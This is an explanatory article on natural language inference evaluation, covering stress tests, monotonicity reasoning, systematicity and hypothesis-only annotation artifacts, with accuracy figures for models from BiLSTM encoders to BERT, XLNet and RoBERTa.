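# Stress tests and monotonicity probes: what benchmark accuracy hides about generalisation in language models

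## What do stress tests and monotonicity probes measure?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true, false or neither. Researchers use it to test how well language models handle meaning. Since about 2018, they have shown that models with high scores on the standard NLI datasets can systematically fail simple inferences of the same kind. Two kinds of test revealed these failures. Stress tests isolate one feature of language, such as negation or word overlap, and score it separately. Monotonicity probes test whether a model correctly predicts when a phrase can be replaced by a more general or more specific one without making the sentence false, which depends on words such as "no" and "few".

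### The task and its two large datasets

If the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" is true, the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must also be true, so the pair is labelled entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false, since dogs cannot run and sit at once, so the label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so the label is neutral. These examples come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), as reported in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015).

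According to a survey of diagnostic datasets by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), Dagan and Glickman proposed the task in 2004 under the name of textual entailment, and a series of public challenges followed from 2005 to 2011. The only labels at first were entailment and no entailment, until a three-label version came in 2008. The early datasets held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network.

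Bowman and colleagues solved the problem of size in SNLI by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write sentences. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. Every premise therefore had one hypothesis per label, which kept the labels balanced. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each supplied a label, and the majority of the five votes became the "gold" label. Individual votes matched it 89% of the time.

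The premises in SNLI are photo captions, which describe concrete scenes in short sentences. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) write in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that talk of time, belief or obligation is "rare enough to be irrelevant to task performance" in such text. Their own dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. It kept SNLI's method but took its premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Only five genres appear in the training data, so a model can be tested on those five ("matched") and on the other five ("mismatched"). *Lost in Inference* (2024) still used both datasets to evaluate large language models.

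The mismatched test measures generalisation to new subjects and styles, but workers wrote its hypotheses to much the same instructions as those in the training data. The best of the three models that Williams and colleagues tried in 2017 scored 72.3% on the matched genres and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. The change of subject and style made almost no difference to its accuracy, but we can infer little from this about how the model would do if the kind of inference changed.

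### What an average leaves out

Benchmark makers normally collect one pool of examples, release most of it for training and hold back the rest for testing. SNLI has 550,152 pairs for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. The same kind of crowdworker wrote all of them, so any regularity in the training pairs will probably hold in the test pairs too, even if it only reflects how crowdworkers write. A model that has learned a heuristic, meaning a pattern that works on the common examples, gets nearly full marks whether or not the pattern is a valid rule of inference. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data and models, concluded that test data from the same distribution as the training data cannot expose this problem.

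One of the baselines tested by Williams and colleagues ignored word order. It turned each word into a list of numbers and added up the lists, one sum for the premise and one for the hypothesis, so it could not tell "some dogs chased no cats" from "no dogs chased some cats". Trained and tested on SNLI in 2017, it scored 80.6%, against 86.7% for the best model in the comparison, so it seems that about four in five test pairs could be answered without using word order to work out who did what to whom.

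Rare types of example add a second difficulty, because failing them barely lowers the overall score. If one test pair in a hundred depends on how the word "few" affects an inference, a model that gets every such pair wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

A test pair that contains a word such as "no" or "every" does not necessarily test whether a model understands that word, because the pair's label may not depend on the word's logical role. Williams and colleagues grouped pairs by the words they contained. Negation occurred in 5% of the SNLI development pairs and 31% of those in MultiNLI, quantifiers such as "many" and "all" in 33% and 63%, and the word "if" in 4% and 15%. The three baselines did slightly better on pairs with negation than on the whole set. Williams and colleagues suspected that the models were using negation as a sign of contradiction, which was the right label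 for 48% of those pairs. If they were right, a bad rule was raising the models' scores on the pairs one would use to check how they handle negation.

A stress test is designed to avoid this problem. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, borrowed the term from engineering, where it means testing a system beyond its normal operating load to find its weak points. For NLI, they built large sets of pairs with labels known in advance, each focused on one phenomenon, and scored each set separately. One set adds the words "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis. The added clause is always true, so the longer hypothesis is true exactly when the original is, and the correct label doesn't change. If accuracy falls, the model has reacted to the extra words and not to their meaning. Schlegel and colleagues use the term a little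 more widely, for any controlled evaluation of one type of reasoning or one linguistic ability, and they call a model "brittle" if it does much worse on such data than on its original test set. A monotonicity probe is a stress test in this wider sense. It examines only the labels a model returns, not the model's internal workings.

### Chance level, and scores below it

A model that guesses evenly among three labels will be right about 33% of the time, or 50% with two equally common labels. When the labels are unequal, a model can beat guessing by always giving the most common answer. For example, after Bowman and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment, always answering "non-entailment" scored 66% on SNLI. A score of 60% may therefore be good or poor, depending on the mix of labels.

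Scores well below chance need a different explanation from scores at chance. In one of their sets, Naik and colleagues replaced a word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", and labelled every pair a contradiction. On the 1,734 pairs made from the mismatched genres, a model that added up its words, like the one described above, got 3.6% right, or about 62 pairs. Guessing would have got about 578 right, give or take 20 or so. To be wrong so reliably, a model must consistently favour some other answer. It might do this if it had learned, for instance, that two sentences with nearly all their words in common agree with each other.

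If every item in a test set has the same correct label, a score of zero doesn't show whether a model applies a wrong rule or always gives the same wrong answer, such as "entailment". In a balanced set with two labels, always giving the same answer scores 50%, so a score near zero means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of pair but swaps their labels. With monotonicity, one can predict which rule would cause this reversal.

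### The rule of monotonicity

Monotonicity concerns pairs of sentences that differ by one replacement, where the new phrase is either more general or more specific than the old one. You can broaden a phrase by replacing a word with a hypernym, which is a more general word ("dog" to "animal"), by deleting a modifier ("French dinner" to "dinner"), or by adding an alternative with "or". You can narrow it by using a hyponym, which is a more specific word ("animal" to "dog"), or by adding a modifier or a further condition with "and".

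Most simple sentences, if true, stay true when a word is replaced with a more general one. If some puppies ran, then some dogs ran. The position after "some" is called an upward context. The position after "no" is a downward context, where a word can be replaced with a more specific one. If no cats ran, then no small cats ran, but it does not follow that no animals ran. Some positions allow neither replacement, and these are called non-monotone. "Exactly one man ran quickly" does not entail "exactly one man ran", because other men may have run slowly. The reverse inference also fails, because the one man who ran may have run slowly.

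Determiners such as "every", "some" and "no" have two arguments, the noun phrase that follows (A) and the rest of the statement (B), and each argument has its own direction. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) lists the directions for the common determiners. For the determiners below, the directions follow from the conditions under which the sentence is true. Here A and B are sets, A ⊆ B means that everything in A is also in B, and A ∩ B is the set of things in both.

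| Determiner | True when | First argument (A) | Second argument (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | A ⊆ B | downward | upward |
| some | A ∩ B is not empty | upward | upward |
| no | A ∩ B is empty | downward | downward |
| exactly two | A ∩ B has two members | non-monotone | non-monotone |

The two arguments of "every" allow replacements in opposite directions. In "Every person bought a movie ticket", the first argument, "person", is downward, so we can replace it with a narrower phrase and get "Every young person bought a movie ticket." The second argument, "bought a movie ticket", is upward, so we can then replace it with a broader phrase and get "Every young person bought a ticket." Let Y be the set of young people, P people, M buyers of movie tickets and T buyers of tickets. The premise is P ⊆ M, so Y ⊆ P ⊆ M ⊆ T, and therefore Y ⊆ T. Replacements in the other direction are not valid.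 For example, the premise does not entail that every person bought a cheap movie ticket, or that every living thing bought a movie ticket.

Contexts can be nested. If upward counts as +1 and downward as −1, the polarity, or direction, at any point in a sentence is the product of the signs of all the operators that apply there, so two reversals cancel.

In "Not all new workers joined for a dinner", the phrase "new workers" is the first argument of "all", which behaves like "every" and gives it the sign −1. The word "not" contributes another −1. The product is +1, so the position is upward and a more general phrase may replace "new workers". The sentence therefore entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner". Ordinary reasoning confirms this, because if not all new workers joined, at least one new worker stayed away, and that person is also a worker. The converse fails, because the worker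 who stayed away might not be new. The phrase "joined for a dinner" is the second argument of "all", with sign +1, which "not" turns into −1. This position is downward, so a more specific phrase may replace it, and the sentence entails "Not all new workers joined for a French dinner". This is correct because someone who came to no dinner came to no French dinner.

Many words besides determiners are downward operators. Yanaka and colleagues list several, including "never", "deny", "lack of", "rarely", "without" and "if". Any of them can combine with a determiner. In "When every young person bought a ticket, that shop was open", the word "when" reverses the direction of inference in both arguments of "every", so the sentence entails "When every person bought a movie ticket, that shop was open."

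Let the polarity *s* be +1 for an upward position, −1 for a downward position and 0 for a non-monotone position. Let *r* be +1 if the replacement is more general and −1 if it is more specific. The pair is an entailment when *s* × *r* = +1 and a non-entailment when the product is −1. When the product is 0, neither a more general nor a more specific replacement guarantees an entailment.

Suppose a model uses *r* but ignores *s*, so it answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is more general. It gets every upward pair right and every downward pair wrong. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 50%, the same as random guessing, even though its errors are systematic. This is why a monotonicity probe needs a separate score for each direction, and why datasets such as MED, the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset of Yanaka and colleagues, mark every pair as upward, downward or non-monotone.

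To apply the full rule, a model needs three abilities. It must recognise that puppies are dogs, which is a fact about vocabulary. It must identify the words that reverse an inference. It must also use the structure of the sentence to work out which of those words apply to the changed phrase, which no model could do by adding up words. We cannot tell from a failure on a single pair which ability was missing.

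### Systematicity and productivity

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, connect monotonicity to systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of parts and rules that one already knows. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn put forward the concept in 1988, in a critique of neural networks as models of the mind. They observed that people's linguistic abilities are linked, so that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book could well understand one sentence but not the other, because each entry in a phrase book stands alone.

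Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the point to inference. "John and Mary went to the store" implies that John went to the store, and the same holds with three or four names. They held that a human mind able to draw this conclusion from two names and from four can also draw it from three, but that nothing in the design of the neural networks of the time ensured this.

Productivity is the related ability to form an unlimited number of sentences from a finite stock of words and rules. Nobody can understand a sentence of ten thousand words, but Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limits of memory and attention rather than a missing rule, noting that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. In tests of NLI models, productivity means applying known rules at greater depths of embedding (clauses within clauses) than in the training examples.

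Philosophers went on to argue about whether a neural network could be systematic without simply implementing the kind of symbol-processing machine that Fodor and Pylyshyn favoured. *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004) refers to some twenty years of such discussion. A behavioural test does not settle that dispute, because it can only show whether a network has gaps in its systematicity.

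Monotonicity suits such a test because a few rules determine the labels of very many sentences. Yanaka and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, used eight quantifiers, four upward and four downward, and seven kinds of replacement, which gives 56 combinations for a sentence with one quantifier. Each further clause adds another quantifier, and at the greatest depth they generated, five quantifiers, there are 8⁵ or 32,768 possible sequences. Someone who knows the eight signs, the seven kinds of replacement and how to multiply signs can label them all. Such a person can tell, for example, that "Some puppies which chased no cats ran" entails "Some dogs which chased no small cats ran" without having seen either sentence before.

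A program can also generate the sentences and work out their labels, which lets the experimenter choose which combinations appear in training and which appear only in the test. An ordinary collection of crowdworkers' sentences doesn't allow that control.

### The argument and its three rivals

The case against benchmark scores is that some models with high scores get rare but simple cases wrong, so they must owe those scores to something other than following the rule. A model that followed the rule would be right on rare cases as well as common ones, because the rule applies regardless of how common a case is. The argument is logically valid, but its weak point is the assumption that a wrong answer on the test means the model failed to follow the rule. There are three other possible explanations for a wrong answer.

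Missing training data is the most serious of these explanations. Yanaka and colleagues warned in 2020 that a model trained on MultiNLI may look much worse than it is, because MultiNLI contains few examples of the relevant patterns. A model is unlikely to learn how "few" affects an inference if no training pair depends on it. If this explanation is right, the model probably still lacks the rule, but because of the dataset rather than a limited capacity to learn. Schlegel and colleagues similarly distinguish stress tests without their own training examples, which show what a model learned from its original data, from tests that supply such examples, which can show whether that kind of model can learn the skill at all. If missing data fully explains the failure, suitable training should fix it, even for combinations that the new examples left out.

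Faulty labels could also explain low scores, since programs produced most of the labels. Replacing a word with its opposite does not always create a contradiction. In a sample of 100 antonym pairs from Naik and colleagues, at least two of three human judges agreed with the label for 86%. Label errors at that rate cannot account for a score of 3.6%, because a perfect model would still have scored about 86%. The labels are more doubtful for monotonicity. When Yanaka and colleagues built MED, they had workers judge 15,339 pairs that already had labels from the calculus. All three workers agreed with the calculated label for only 3,354 pairs, and none agreed with it for 3,650. Some of this disagreement reflects clumsy sentences, which the workers could mark as unnatural, and the team drew the crowdsourced part of MED from the pairs with full agreement. Tests built without such filtering may contain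 many faulty labels.

Finally, the model may have learned different definitions of the labels from those the test uses. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that each report the sinking of a boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event and neutral if they do not. SNLI assumes the same event, because its workers wrote about a single photograph. All five workers labelled "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road" as a contradiction, though both could be true on the same day. SNLI's workers also applied a loose standard of entailment. All five accepted that "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport", although the males might be boys. The workers who checked MED used a stricter definition, under which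 the hypothesis must be true in any situation that the premise describes. MED merges contradiction and neutral into non-entailment, which removes the ambiguity about events, but a model trained on SNLI may still apply the looser standard of entailment to a test of logic.

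## What happened when high-scoring models took the first stress tests?

*Shortcut-Stacked Sentence Encoders for Multi-Domain Inference* (Nie and Bansal, 2017) presented the NLI model that ranked first among single models (as opposed to groups of models voting together) in RepEval 2017, a public contest on MultiNLI. The model was a sentence encoder. It used layers of BiLSTMs, neural networks that process words in order from both ends of a sentence, to turn the premise and the hypothesis into separate lists of numbers. A classifier then compared the two lists and chose a label. The model scored 74.2% on the matched genres of MultiNLI. In 2018, Naik and colleagues studied its mistakes there and built their stress tests from what they found.

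### The errors behind the tests

Naik and colleagues sampled 100 of the model's errors on the matched and mismatched development sets and sorted them by likely cause. The most common cause was word overlap, which accounted for 29% of the matched errors. When the two sentences shared many words, the model tended to answer "entailment" whether or not that was correct, and when they shared very few, it tended to answer "neutral". For example, it wrongly judged that "could it not result in a decline in Postal Service volumes across-the-board?" entails "There may not be a decline in Postal Service volumes across-the-board."

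Negation came next, at 13% of the errors. In these cases, a word such as "no" or "not" seemed to lead the model to answer "contradiction". In one example, the premise was that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* was dwindling, and the hypothesis was that the show was "no longer enthusiastically attended". The gold label was entailment, but the model predicted contradiction. Antonyms accounted for 5% of the errors, numbers for 4%, a premise much longer than the hypothesis for 3%, and bad grammar or spelling for 3%. Missing knowledge of the world explained 12%, and 6% were unclear even to people. The team could find no cause for 26%.

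These percentages are judgments about why a network went wrong, and a single wrong answer cannot confirm them. The Postal Service pair has high word overlap and "not" in both sentences, so it could have been counted under either word overlap or negation. *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025) still used these categories, applying them to ELECTRA-small, a small pre-trained model. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% on SNLI to 74.9% on automatically altered pairs, and word overlap was again the largest cause of error.

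One way to check such judgments is to vary a single feature across thousands of pairs. Naik and colleagues did this for the six categories from word overlap to spelling, which together covered 57% of the matched errors. They left out world knowledge because pairs that test it are hard to generate without human help.

### How a program can make thousands of labelled pairs

The suite has three classes of test. Competence tests check whether a model can reason about antonyms and numbers, distraction tests add irrelevant words, and a noise test adds spelling mistakes.

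For the antonym test, a program took each sentence in the MultiNLI development set, identified the likely sense of its adjectives and nouns, and replaced one of them with an antonym from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. The original sentence became the premise and the altered one the hypothesis. This produced 1,561 contradictions from the matched genres, in addition to the mismatched ones described earlier.

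MultiNLI contains few quantities, so the number test uses sentences from a collection of algebra problems. The team kept about 2,500 single sentences that contained a number and a named person, place or organisation, and used a rule-based program to write hypotheses for each. For example, "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" entails "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement". A hypothesis that changes 350 to another number, or says "less than 350", contradicts the premise. Swapping the premise and hypothesis of the entailed pair makes a neutral pair, because someone with less than 750 pounds may or may not have 350. This produced 7,596 pairs, none of which requires solving the original algebra problem.

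The distraction tests rely on tautologies, statements that are true in every possible situation. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors and false is not true". Because "false is not true" is always true, the whole hypothesis is true exactly when there are animals outdoors, which the premise guarantees. If the first half were "The pets are sitting on a couch", the premise would make it false, and therefore the whole hypothesis false, so the pair would remain a contradiction. If it were "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", the premise would not settle whether it was true, and so would not settle the whole hypothesis either. In general, *h* ∧ *T* is equivalent to *h* for any hypothesis *h* and tautology *T*, and the same holds for a premise *p*.

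The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis. Despite its name, it lowers the share of words the premise and hypothesis have in common. The negation test adds "and false is not true" in the same place. The length test adds "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise. For the spelling test, a program picks one word in the hypothesis and either swaps two neighbouring letters, turning "the" into "teh", or replaces a letter with one beside it on the keyboard.

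The distraction and spelling tests reuse the benchmark's development pairs with their original labels, so only the added words or typing errors can lower a model's accuracy.

### The scores

Naik and colleagues tested four published sentence encoders and two simple baselines. The baselines were a single BiLSTM and CBOW, a model that adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence. The table gives their 2018 accuracy on pairs from the matched genres, except for the number test, which isn't divided by genre.

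| Model | MultiNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's encoder | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Gated-attention ensemble | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
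| BiLSTM baseline | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| CBOW baseline | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |

Every model did worse on every test than on the benchmark. Nie and Bansal's encoder had the best benchmark score and the worst scores on numbers, word overlap, negation and spelling. That comparison is somewhat biased against it, because the suite targets weaknesses found in its own errors. The drops in the other five models are better evidence, because nobody chose the tests by looking at their mistakes. The plain BiLSTM beat three of the four published encoders on word overlap and negation, although all four had scored higher on the benchmark.

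Nie and Bansal's encoder lost 23 points when one word was mistyped, while the gated-attention ensemble lost only five. Naik and colleagues attributed the difference to how the models represent words. Nie and Bansal's encoder looks up whole words in a fixed list, which has no entry for "teh", whereas the ensemble also builds representations of words from their letters. RiverCorners and the BiLSTM baseline use whole words too, but they average over all the words in a sentence, which probably reduces the effect of a single bad one.

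### False entailments on antonyms and numbers

On the antonym test, the models mostly answered "entailment". That answer made up an average of 86.4% of the four published models' errors on the matched pairs. Of the gated-attention ensemble's roughly 1,380 errors, about three were "neutral" and the rest were "entailment". A model that treats word overlap as a sign of entailment would be expected to make this mistake.

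The models could handle some antonyms. Naik and colleagues found that, among the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst published model got right, 89.8% had appeared in contradictions in the training data, against 57.2% of those that both got wrong. Seeing a pair used this way in training evidently helped, but it often wasn't enough.

The models made two main kinds of error on the number test, so they weren't simply answering "entailment" to everything. Nie and Bansal's encoder and the BiLSTM baseline had 4,337 errors in common. In 78.3% of these, they labelled a neutral pair (1,703 errors) or a contradiction (1,695) as an entailment. Most of the rest were true entailments containing "more than" or "less than", which the models labelled contradictions. The team suspected that crowdworkers had often used those phrases when asked to write a false sentence. A model that made both kinds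 of error would accept most of the wrong hypotheses and reject some of the right ones, which could explain how the encoder's score fell to 21.2%, well below chance.

### Why "not" did not simply trigger "contradiction"

The negation results may have more than one cause. The obvious one is that the models had learned to associate "not" with contradiction. Williams and colleagues suspected this of their baselines in 2017, and the 13% of errors classified under negation are consistent with it. If this were the only cause, adding "and false is not true" should have made the models label many entailed and neutral pairs as contradictions.

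Accuracy fell by an average of about 23 points. Naik and colleagues found more false neutrals in all the models than on the original development set, but no increase in false contradictions. Their explanation was that "false", "is" and "true" were also new words, which made the hypothesis less similar to the premise and so pushed the models towards "neutral".

The word-overlap test supports this, because "and true is true" contains no negation but still lowered the BiLSTM baseline's accuracy by 13.2 points, compared with 18.8 for the version with "not". Across the six models, the negated tautology lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points more than the plain one. The loss from the plain tautology was well over half the loss from the negated one for five models, and exactly half for CBOW. False neutrals made up 33% to 39% of the models' errors on the matched development set. On the word-overlap test,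 they made up 43% of errors for Nie and Bansal's encoder and 74% to 86% for the other models.

The extra loss might still come from "not", although the negated tautology also has one more word and contains "false". The test also doesn't rule out that "not" misleads a model when it belongs to the main statement, as "no longer" did in the *Lion King* example. But it does count against the idea that "not" alone triggers "contradiction" wherever it occurs. A test named after a phenomenon can lower a model's score for some other reason, and detecting that here required both the breakdown of errors and a similar test without the negation.

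### Retraining on the tautology

Another experiment is relevant to the missing-data explanation. Naik and colleagues retrained two of the models on the MultiNLI training pairs plus a copy of each pair with "and false is not true" added. They then tested the models on the ordinary development set, the negation test, and a new version of the negation test that used "green is not red".

On the matched pairs, the retrained BiLSTM scored 70.2% on the development set, as before, and 68.9% on the negation test, up from 51.4%. With "green is not red" as the added tautology, it scored only 49.0%. There is no score for this tautology before retraining, but 49.0% is slightly below the original BiLSTM's score on "false is not true". The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore only that particular string of words, rather than irrelevant true statements in general.

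The results for Nie and Bansal's encoder are harder to interpret. Naik and colleagues write that it got worse on all the tests after retraining, and its development score did fall, from 74.2% to 66.6%. But according to their tables, its score on the negation test rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. The retrained model scored about the same, 49.9%, with a new tautology, "green is not red". What little it learned may have carried over, but we can't tell without a score on the new tautology from before retraining. With either tautology, it still scored about 17 points below its development score.

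The experiment used one training phrase and two models, so it cannot show that broader training would fail. Later researchers explored that possibility more carefully, for example by fine-tuning models on small samples of a stress test, a method called inoculation.

### Are the sentences too unnatural to count?

People don't normally end a sentence with "and false is not true." Because they expect what others tell them to be relevant, they might look for a hidden point in the extra clause. Naik and colleagues anticipated this objection and asked three annotators to label samples from the tests. The annotators' answers matched the intended label for 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs. For the number pairs, at least two of the three annotators agreed with the label 91% of the time, slightly more often than for the antonym pairs.

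The checks show that people can ignore the tautologies and that most of the labels are right. As with the antonyms, wrong labels are far too rare to explain the models' low scores. But the team gave no agreement figure for the negation or spelling tests. The negation labels are probably about as reliable as the word-overlap labels, because the two sets are built so similarly, but this is an inference.

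Even if all the labels are correct, a model's behaviour on sentences nobody writes may be of little interest. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, called the examples artificial and "maybe less meaningful" than those of a rival test of sentence structure, but still thought that a robust system should be able to disregard irrelevant information, including tautologies. Their view seems right for the distraction tests, which show that a model's answer depends on something it should ignore but don't measure how often this would matter in real text.

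*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) tested how models handle numbers, partly on real text. It combined the number test and a set of arithmetic problems with three sets drawn from news reports, Reddit headlines and earlier NLI challenges. Averaged over the five sets, nine published NLI models did no better than a baseline that always gives the most common label.

### Changing a single word

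*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) introduced another test, which avoided strange sentences. Each hypothesis was a premise from SNLI's training set with one word changed, or occasionally a short phrase such as "electric guitar". If a man is holding a saxophone in the premise and an electric guitar in the hypothesis, the label is contradiction, because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event. "A little girl is very sad" entails "A little girl is very unhappy". Every replacement word already occurred in the SNLI training data, so a model could not fail merely because the word was new to it.

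The team removed sentences in which the new word and its neighbour made an unusual combination. Three crowdworkers then judged whether the sentences in each remaining pair described the same event and whether the second added anything new. The team dropped any pair in which at least one worker found the new sentence incorrect or ungrammatical, which left 8,193 pairs. They estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI, so the new test was easier for people.

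It was much harder for the models. Nie and Bansal's encoder, trained this time on SNLI, fell from 86.0% on the SNLI test set to 62.2%. ESIM, which also matches up individual words across the two sentences, fell from 87.9% to 65.6%, and a third model, Decomposable Attention, fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. A simple program that looked up the two differing words in WordNet scored 85.8%. KIM, a version of ESIM with WordNet's information built in, scored 83.5%.

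A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any of these systems, because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. Glockner and colleagues warned against using the set as a main benchmark for this reason. Some labels are also inconsistent. *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that replacing "tomatoes" with "carrots" in a list of a market seller's goods was labelled neutral, but replacing them with "pumpkins" was labelled a contradiction. The set is still useful for showing that the models mislabelled many contradictions in sentences that people found easy.

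The errors depended heavily on what the training data contained. ESIM got 96.1% of the colour pairs right but only 3.3% of those about planets, which rarely occur in photo captions. It scored 40.2% when its training data had no contradiction with the same two words in the same roles, 70.6% when there were one to four such examples, and 98.5% when there were a hundred or more. Decomposable Attention did worst on contradicting words with similar meanings. Its stored representations of words are based on the contexts in which the words appear in large amounts of text, and "Japan" and "China" appear in similar contexts.

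This is good evidence for the missing-data explanation, at least for vocabulary. A model can't work out from a general rule that Mars is not Venus, so it has to learn that from its training data. But the distraction tests require no such facts. This suggests that a model trained on much more text should improve a great deal on single-word changes and perhaps less on the distraction tests.

### Models that had read more

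BERT, released in late 2018, made it possible to check this. Its developers first trained it to fill in missing words in a very large body of text, and other researchers could then fine-tune it on NLI. In Chien and Kalita's experiments, the smaller version of BERT scored 92.2% on the single-word test and the larger version scored 94.2%. Li and colleagues found that BERT recognised 93% of the contradictions and 98% of the entailments, so it was not always answering "contradiction". Their copy of ESIM recognised 47% of the contradictions and 99% of the entailments.

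In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) tested BERT and two of its successors, XLNet and RoBERTa, on the older suite. All three models were fine-tuned on MultiNLI. The table again gives accuracy on the matched pairs.

| Model | MultiNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
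|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |

The new models did far better on antonyms and numbers, and the length test hardly affected them. Aspillaga and colleagues concluded that they were more robust than their predecessors but still fragile. On the negation test, it is doubtful that they were more robust. The three models lost 29 to 31 points when "and false is not true" was added after the hypothesis, while the plain BiLSTM of 2018 had lost 19. The new models still scored higher on this test, mainly because their scores were higher before the phrase was added.

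Aspillaga and colleagues report that, for BERT and XLNet, over 90% of the errors on the negation test were entailments labelled neutral. RoBERTa tended to make the opposite mistake, labelling neutral pairs as entailments. The three models had nearly equal scores but failed in at least two different ways, and again neither pattern fits the idea that "not" triggers the label "contradiction".

Reduced word overlap does not fully explain the newer models' errors either. When the team added "and true is true" once to the hypothesis, XLNet's accuracy dropped by about 20 points. If reduced overlap were the only cause, more copies should have lowered accuracy further. Instead, accuracy rose with each repetition and was almost back to its original level with five copies. Adding the same words to the premise made no difference, however many times they were repeated. Aspillaga and colleagues suggested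 that the models pay more attention to the hypothesis, but this would not explain why five tautologies do less harm than one. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has since tested prompted large language models such as GPT-4 with six similar tautologies.

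## Which shortcuts allow a high score without the right rule?

Naik and colleagues looked for shortcuts by studying a model's mistakes, while other researchers started from the datasets. A shortcut can explain a high benchmark score only if it gives the right label on many benchmark pairs. Researchers can check this directly, for instance by hiding the premise from the model.

### Answering without the premise

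An NLI label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a text classifier on single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched genres and 52.3% on the mismatched ones, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

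Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got similar results with a neural network, which scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. They tried the same method on ten datasets, and on six of them it beat always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two in which people wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label.

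Gururangan and colleagues traced these clues, which they called annotation artifacts, to the habits of crowdworkers. To write a true sentence quickly, a worker can replace "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". To write one that may or may not be true, the worker can add a detail or a purpose, so words like "tall", "sad" and "because" become signs of the neutral label. To write a false one, the worker can use "nobody" or "no". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their entailment example contains both "animals" and "outdoors", and their neutral example ends with the purpose "to catch a stick".

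In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues examined, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. Three of the ten words they found most indicative of contradiction were "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps". Most of the captioned photographs show people doing something, so an easy way to contradict a caption is to say that the person is asleep.

No single word accounts for much of the score. Each of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI appeared in at most 3.2% of the contradictions. The classifier combined many weak clues, including sentence length. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

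The hypothesis-only model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still associated contradiction most strongly with "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on NLI data written by language models instead of crowdworkers.

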